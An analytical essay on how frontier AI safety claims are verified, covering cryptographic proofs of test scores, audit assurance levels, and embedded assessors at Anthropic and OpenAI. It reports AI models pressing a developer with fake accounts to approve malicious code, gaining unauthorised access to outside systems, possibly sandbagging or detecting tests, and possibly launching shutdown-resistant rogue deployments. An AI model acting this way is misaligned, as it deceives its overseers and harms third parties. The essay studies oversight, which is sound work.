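A zero-knowledge proof of a score doesn't require trust in a chip maker. In the procedure of Liang and colleagues, the auditor first chooses what to measure, and the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's parameters. The auditor then chooses the test material, and the developer runs the test and returns the score with a proof. The developer can't tune the model to the questions, because changed parameters would no longer match the commitment.

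Researchers have produced proofs for a range of models. The smallest in the table comes from *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and the next smallest from *ZKTorch* (2025). *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports the timing for zkLLM, an earlier system.

| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove one run | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt Atlas | 0.25 million | 14 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
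| ZKTorch | 117 million | 599 seconds | 12 seconds |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

The times are not directly comparable, because the first system ran on a laptop and the last on a powerful graphics processor. The last time is also an estimate, because Liang and colleagues added up the times for separate operations on artificial inputs instead of generating a proof for a complete test of a real model.

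If the estimate is right, proving 1,000 test items of 512 tokens each would take about 36 hours on one processor, after roughly half an hour to commit to the model. This is practical for a company, but the items are short. The most computationally demanding step compares every token with every other, so that step takes about 100 times as much work for a text ten times as long. A model that spends hours trying to break into a network may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. Frontier models are also almost certainly much larger than 13 billion parameters.

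Liang and colleagues normally prove a score for how well the model predicts a given text. An auditor can use this score to measure how likely a model is to give a particular refusal. But many safety tests let the model write freely and then judge its answer, and that judgment is harder to reduce to a formula. *Towards Verifiable AI* has a much faster method that takes milliseconds to check, but it replaces some of the cryptographic guarantees with assumptions about how neural networks behave.

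### Which link becomes stronger

A tamper-evident log proves that an entry existed by a certain date and that nobody has altered it since. But if a developer logs an invented refusal rate of 94%, the log will preserve the false figure. Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can rule out an invented score by tying the number to a particular model and test, but they can't show that the test measured the right thing. A model might refuse every question in the test because the questions were crude, and then help someone who asked more cleverly.

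These methods also cannot show that the developer left nothing out. Certificate Transparency comes close to a complete record because browsers can refuse unlogged certificates, and a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. A failed safety test, by contrast, is useful to a developer even if nobody else sees it. A regulator could require developers to run their tests on a platform that records every job automatically, as *AIBoMGen* (2026) does for training. Developers could still run the tests on other computers first, unless someone also monitored those.

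Disclosure must meet several conditions to change conduct, and cryptography helps mainly with one of them, that the disclosed information is true. Cloudflare's lapse shows that cryptography does not ensure anyone reads the records. Penalties also depend on someone with the power to impose them, and Symantec lost its business because Chrome could shut it out of the market. A large cloud company could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to host models without logged test plans and results, though it might be reluctant to turn away its biggest customers.

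A sealed record may still influence the people who make it. Zhou and Yu describe a study their own institute ran on guidelines for research funding. Its hashed plan included a stopping rule. When the main test failed, the researchers withdrew the claim it was meant to support and went back to revise the plan. This is a single laboratory reporting on itself, with no comparison group, so the researchers might have stopped without the sealed plan. They also had much less to lose than a company with a model ready to sell.

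## Assessors with inside access: what the public record leaves out

A developer can seal its test results so that nobody can alter them unnoticed, but the public learns nothing from them until the developer opens them, and some of the most informative evidence stays sealed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information. Some of it would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, would help competitors; keeping the latter secret also serves the company's own interests.

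*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers. Readers of a public report usually can't tell exactly how the company ran a test, whether the result holds in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI developers and would probably get more work under this plan, but their point about confidential evidence is sound.

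### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how far a reader can rely on them:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses particular systems | The best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| 2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word, and looks at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
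| 3 | Takes still less for granted, and covers the full range of systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Can rule out any deception by the company that would matter to the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

An auditor might need to study a model's internal workings, read governance records and interview staff. To protect secrets, a company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a company can change a model within days of an audit.

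Navaie approaches the same problem from the developer's side, with a code of conduct that includes a four-level "disclosure ladder". Under it, a developer lists what it is withholding, why, who may see it, and when it will review the decision. A developer might record, for example, that it is withholding 40 prompts from a biology test because they would help an attacker, that a government institute may read them, and that it will reconsider in a year. The public still can't read the prompts, but it knows that they exist and whom to ask about them. As with preregistration, readers can then learn something from what is missing from the public record, provided that the list is complete.

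### One risk report in two versions

The most direct comparison of public and private evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its models as of mid-July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and raises the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims nobody intended) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic gave METR the internal version, which contained material missing from the public one.

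In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

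The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that such a model would try, and a 30% chance that the company's monitoring would miss the attempt. The overall risk is 0.06%. If the first probability is 50% for the next model and nothing else changes, the overall risk rises to 3%, which is 50 times as high. A reader who thought good monitoring was keeping the risk low would not expect this jump.

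Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Because they worked only from the internal report, they compared two documents that Anthropic had written and could not check either against what happens inside the company. This looks like Level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale.

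One case also can't show that withheld evidence usually makes a company look worse. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report of this kind and judged the redactions justified on balance. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four developers, companies removed some details that supported METR's main claims. A reader who sees only the public version can't tell which way the missing evidence points.

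### The terms of access

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Both companies have since let assessors work inside them.

| | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes in | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor |
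| Who publishes | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor independently |
| Who can redact | Anthropic, within categories fixed in advance | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who can delay publication | No such power announced | OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it decides which information falls into the categories it may redact. So the categories limit Anthropic's power only if it interprets them narrowly. Its other evaluators, such as the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

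OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the company's terms. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine their developer's control during training, testing and internal use. Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access, which would tell readers what it could not examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. That may be long enough to judge a set of tests, but it is too short to follow a model from training to release.

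NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the promised "employee level" access. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do any of this.

The assessors' funding also affects their independence. Donors pay for most of METR's work. METR has accepted no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. METR therefore avoids the usual problem of a certifier depending on fees from the firm it certifies, but few assessors could raise as much from donors. It secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates* page. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments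 could support and fund assessors inside companies.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which partly serves the purpose of Navaie's list.

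METR and Anthropic differed on a second point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Someone who had read only the public evidence would have had much less basis for challenging Anthropic on this.

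### Models that stay inside the company

A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model that it never releases may never get one. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic was using its most capable model only internally. Anthropic covered this "Model 2" in its August report, but a company that disclosed risks only at release would have published nothing about it.

If developers kept more of their best models internal, disclosure at release would cover a smaller share of the risk. A model can do harm without being released, for instance by copying itself to unmonitored computers or interfering with the training of its successor. State laws require some summary reporting on internal use, but only to government.

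Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on how a company runs its models. A tester who receives only the model can't see whether monitoring covers every internal use or how staff respond to a warning.

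METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assesses companies rather than individual model releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether the AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. A system card for a single product could not have answered this question, because the answer depends on the company's defences as well as the model.

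### What tests of behaviour cannot establish

Better access does not remove a problem with the tests themselves. Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that observing a model's behaviour can't prove that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

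A test of 3,000 tasks would have about a 95% chance of catching a model that misbehaved at random in one task out of 1,000. But if the model misbehaved only when it judged that nobody was testing it, even three million clean results would be no evidence against this, whether the tests were published or confidential.

Such doubts already affect how people interpret real results. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models noticing the test. Improved training would be good news about safety, but if the models can recognise tests, every later test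 would be less informative.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as that a model has a certain ability or that its bias stays within a limit. They want evidence from inside the model for claims that it is free of deception or hidden objectives. One method is a linear probe, a simple statistical test on the numbers a model computes while answering. In an experiment they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

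Deception may be rare, in which case most of the probe's alarms would be false. If 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest answers will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Investigators could use the alarms to decide where to look, but not as proof. Seth and Sankarapu themselves say that methods for studying a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to fill the gap. Outside verifiers also usually lack the access these methods need. Assessors inside a company are better placed to get it, and one of OpenAI's four, Goodfire, specialises in this kind of work.

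The paper is weaker in its reading of the law. It compares 21 laws, policies and other instruments, and concludes that several presume evidence that outside verifiers can't obtain. It counts California's SB 53 among the worst cases. But SB 53 requires companies to assess and describe catastrophic risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company may satisfy a law with its own documents while the underlying claim remains unverified. Readers could then mistake a report that complies with the law for proof of safety.

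The argument also bears on METR's October conclusion, which relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities. A test can show that a model has an ability more easily than that it lacks one, and a model might deliberately underperform. Anthropic's report therefore begins its case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Assessors inside the company have an advantage here because they can compare test scores with months of everyday use by staff. A model would have to hide its ability during that everyday use as well as in tests, which is harder, though nobody can say how much harder.

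### Capture, consent and trust

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

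METR can reply that it takes no money from developers, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and published a harsh judgement of Anthropic's report when the company had the right to veto it. Those are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic dictates its conclusions. But METR says in the *Frontier Risk Report* that its need for good working relationships with companies affected the study's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

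The objection about authority is stronger than the one about friendship. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but Anthropic can end METR's access. METR has some protection because Anthropic announced the arrangement, so people would notice if it ended suddenly. This publicity would probably deter a company from expelling an assessor over a mildly critical report, but it might not if the assessor were about to say that the company should stop training its most valuable model.

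One could also object that the public has only exchanged trust in a developer for trust in an assessor. When METR bases a conclusion on redacted evidence, readers cannot check the reasoning. The exchange is still an improvement if the assessor is more independent than the developer and has less to gain from a good result. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer.

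A second assessor could check the first, but only if they use comparable methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned in October 2026 that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare and that repeating a test may require access to a model's parameters, EconoTimes reported.

### What changed inside the companies

Inside access has clearly changed what Anthropic writes. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and expected the public report to be updated to match the second version. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in another report did not adequately support its conclusion, and again expected changes to the public version. A company could make these improvements in disclosure without changing how it trains or monitors a model.

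Assessors have also found faults that developers can fix. According to METR's updates, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, involving a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, also revealed a number of vulnerabilities. Companies have good reason to fix such vulnerabilities, but finding them doesn't show that they were fixed.

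The clearest change in conduct came about almost by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. METR had not yet examined anything. Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing to show its records to someone else, which is close to the mechanism Merton described. The company notified everyone affected and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, where it found no other case as serious.

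These cases do not show how often inside access has this effect. The companies volunteered, so they may be the developers with the least to hide. Nobody has compared them with similar companies that kept assessors out, and Anthropic might eventually have found the missing transcripts anyway. METR's four-company study also let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers know that four companies finished, but not whether a fifth began, saw a bad draft and left. Companies with the worst results are the most likely to leave, so the published cases could look reassuring even if the industry as a whole did not. Illinois's compulsory audits will cover developers that would never have volunteered, but they do not begin until 2028.
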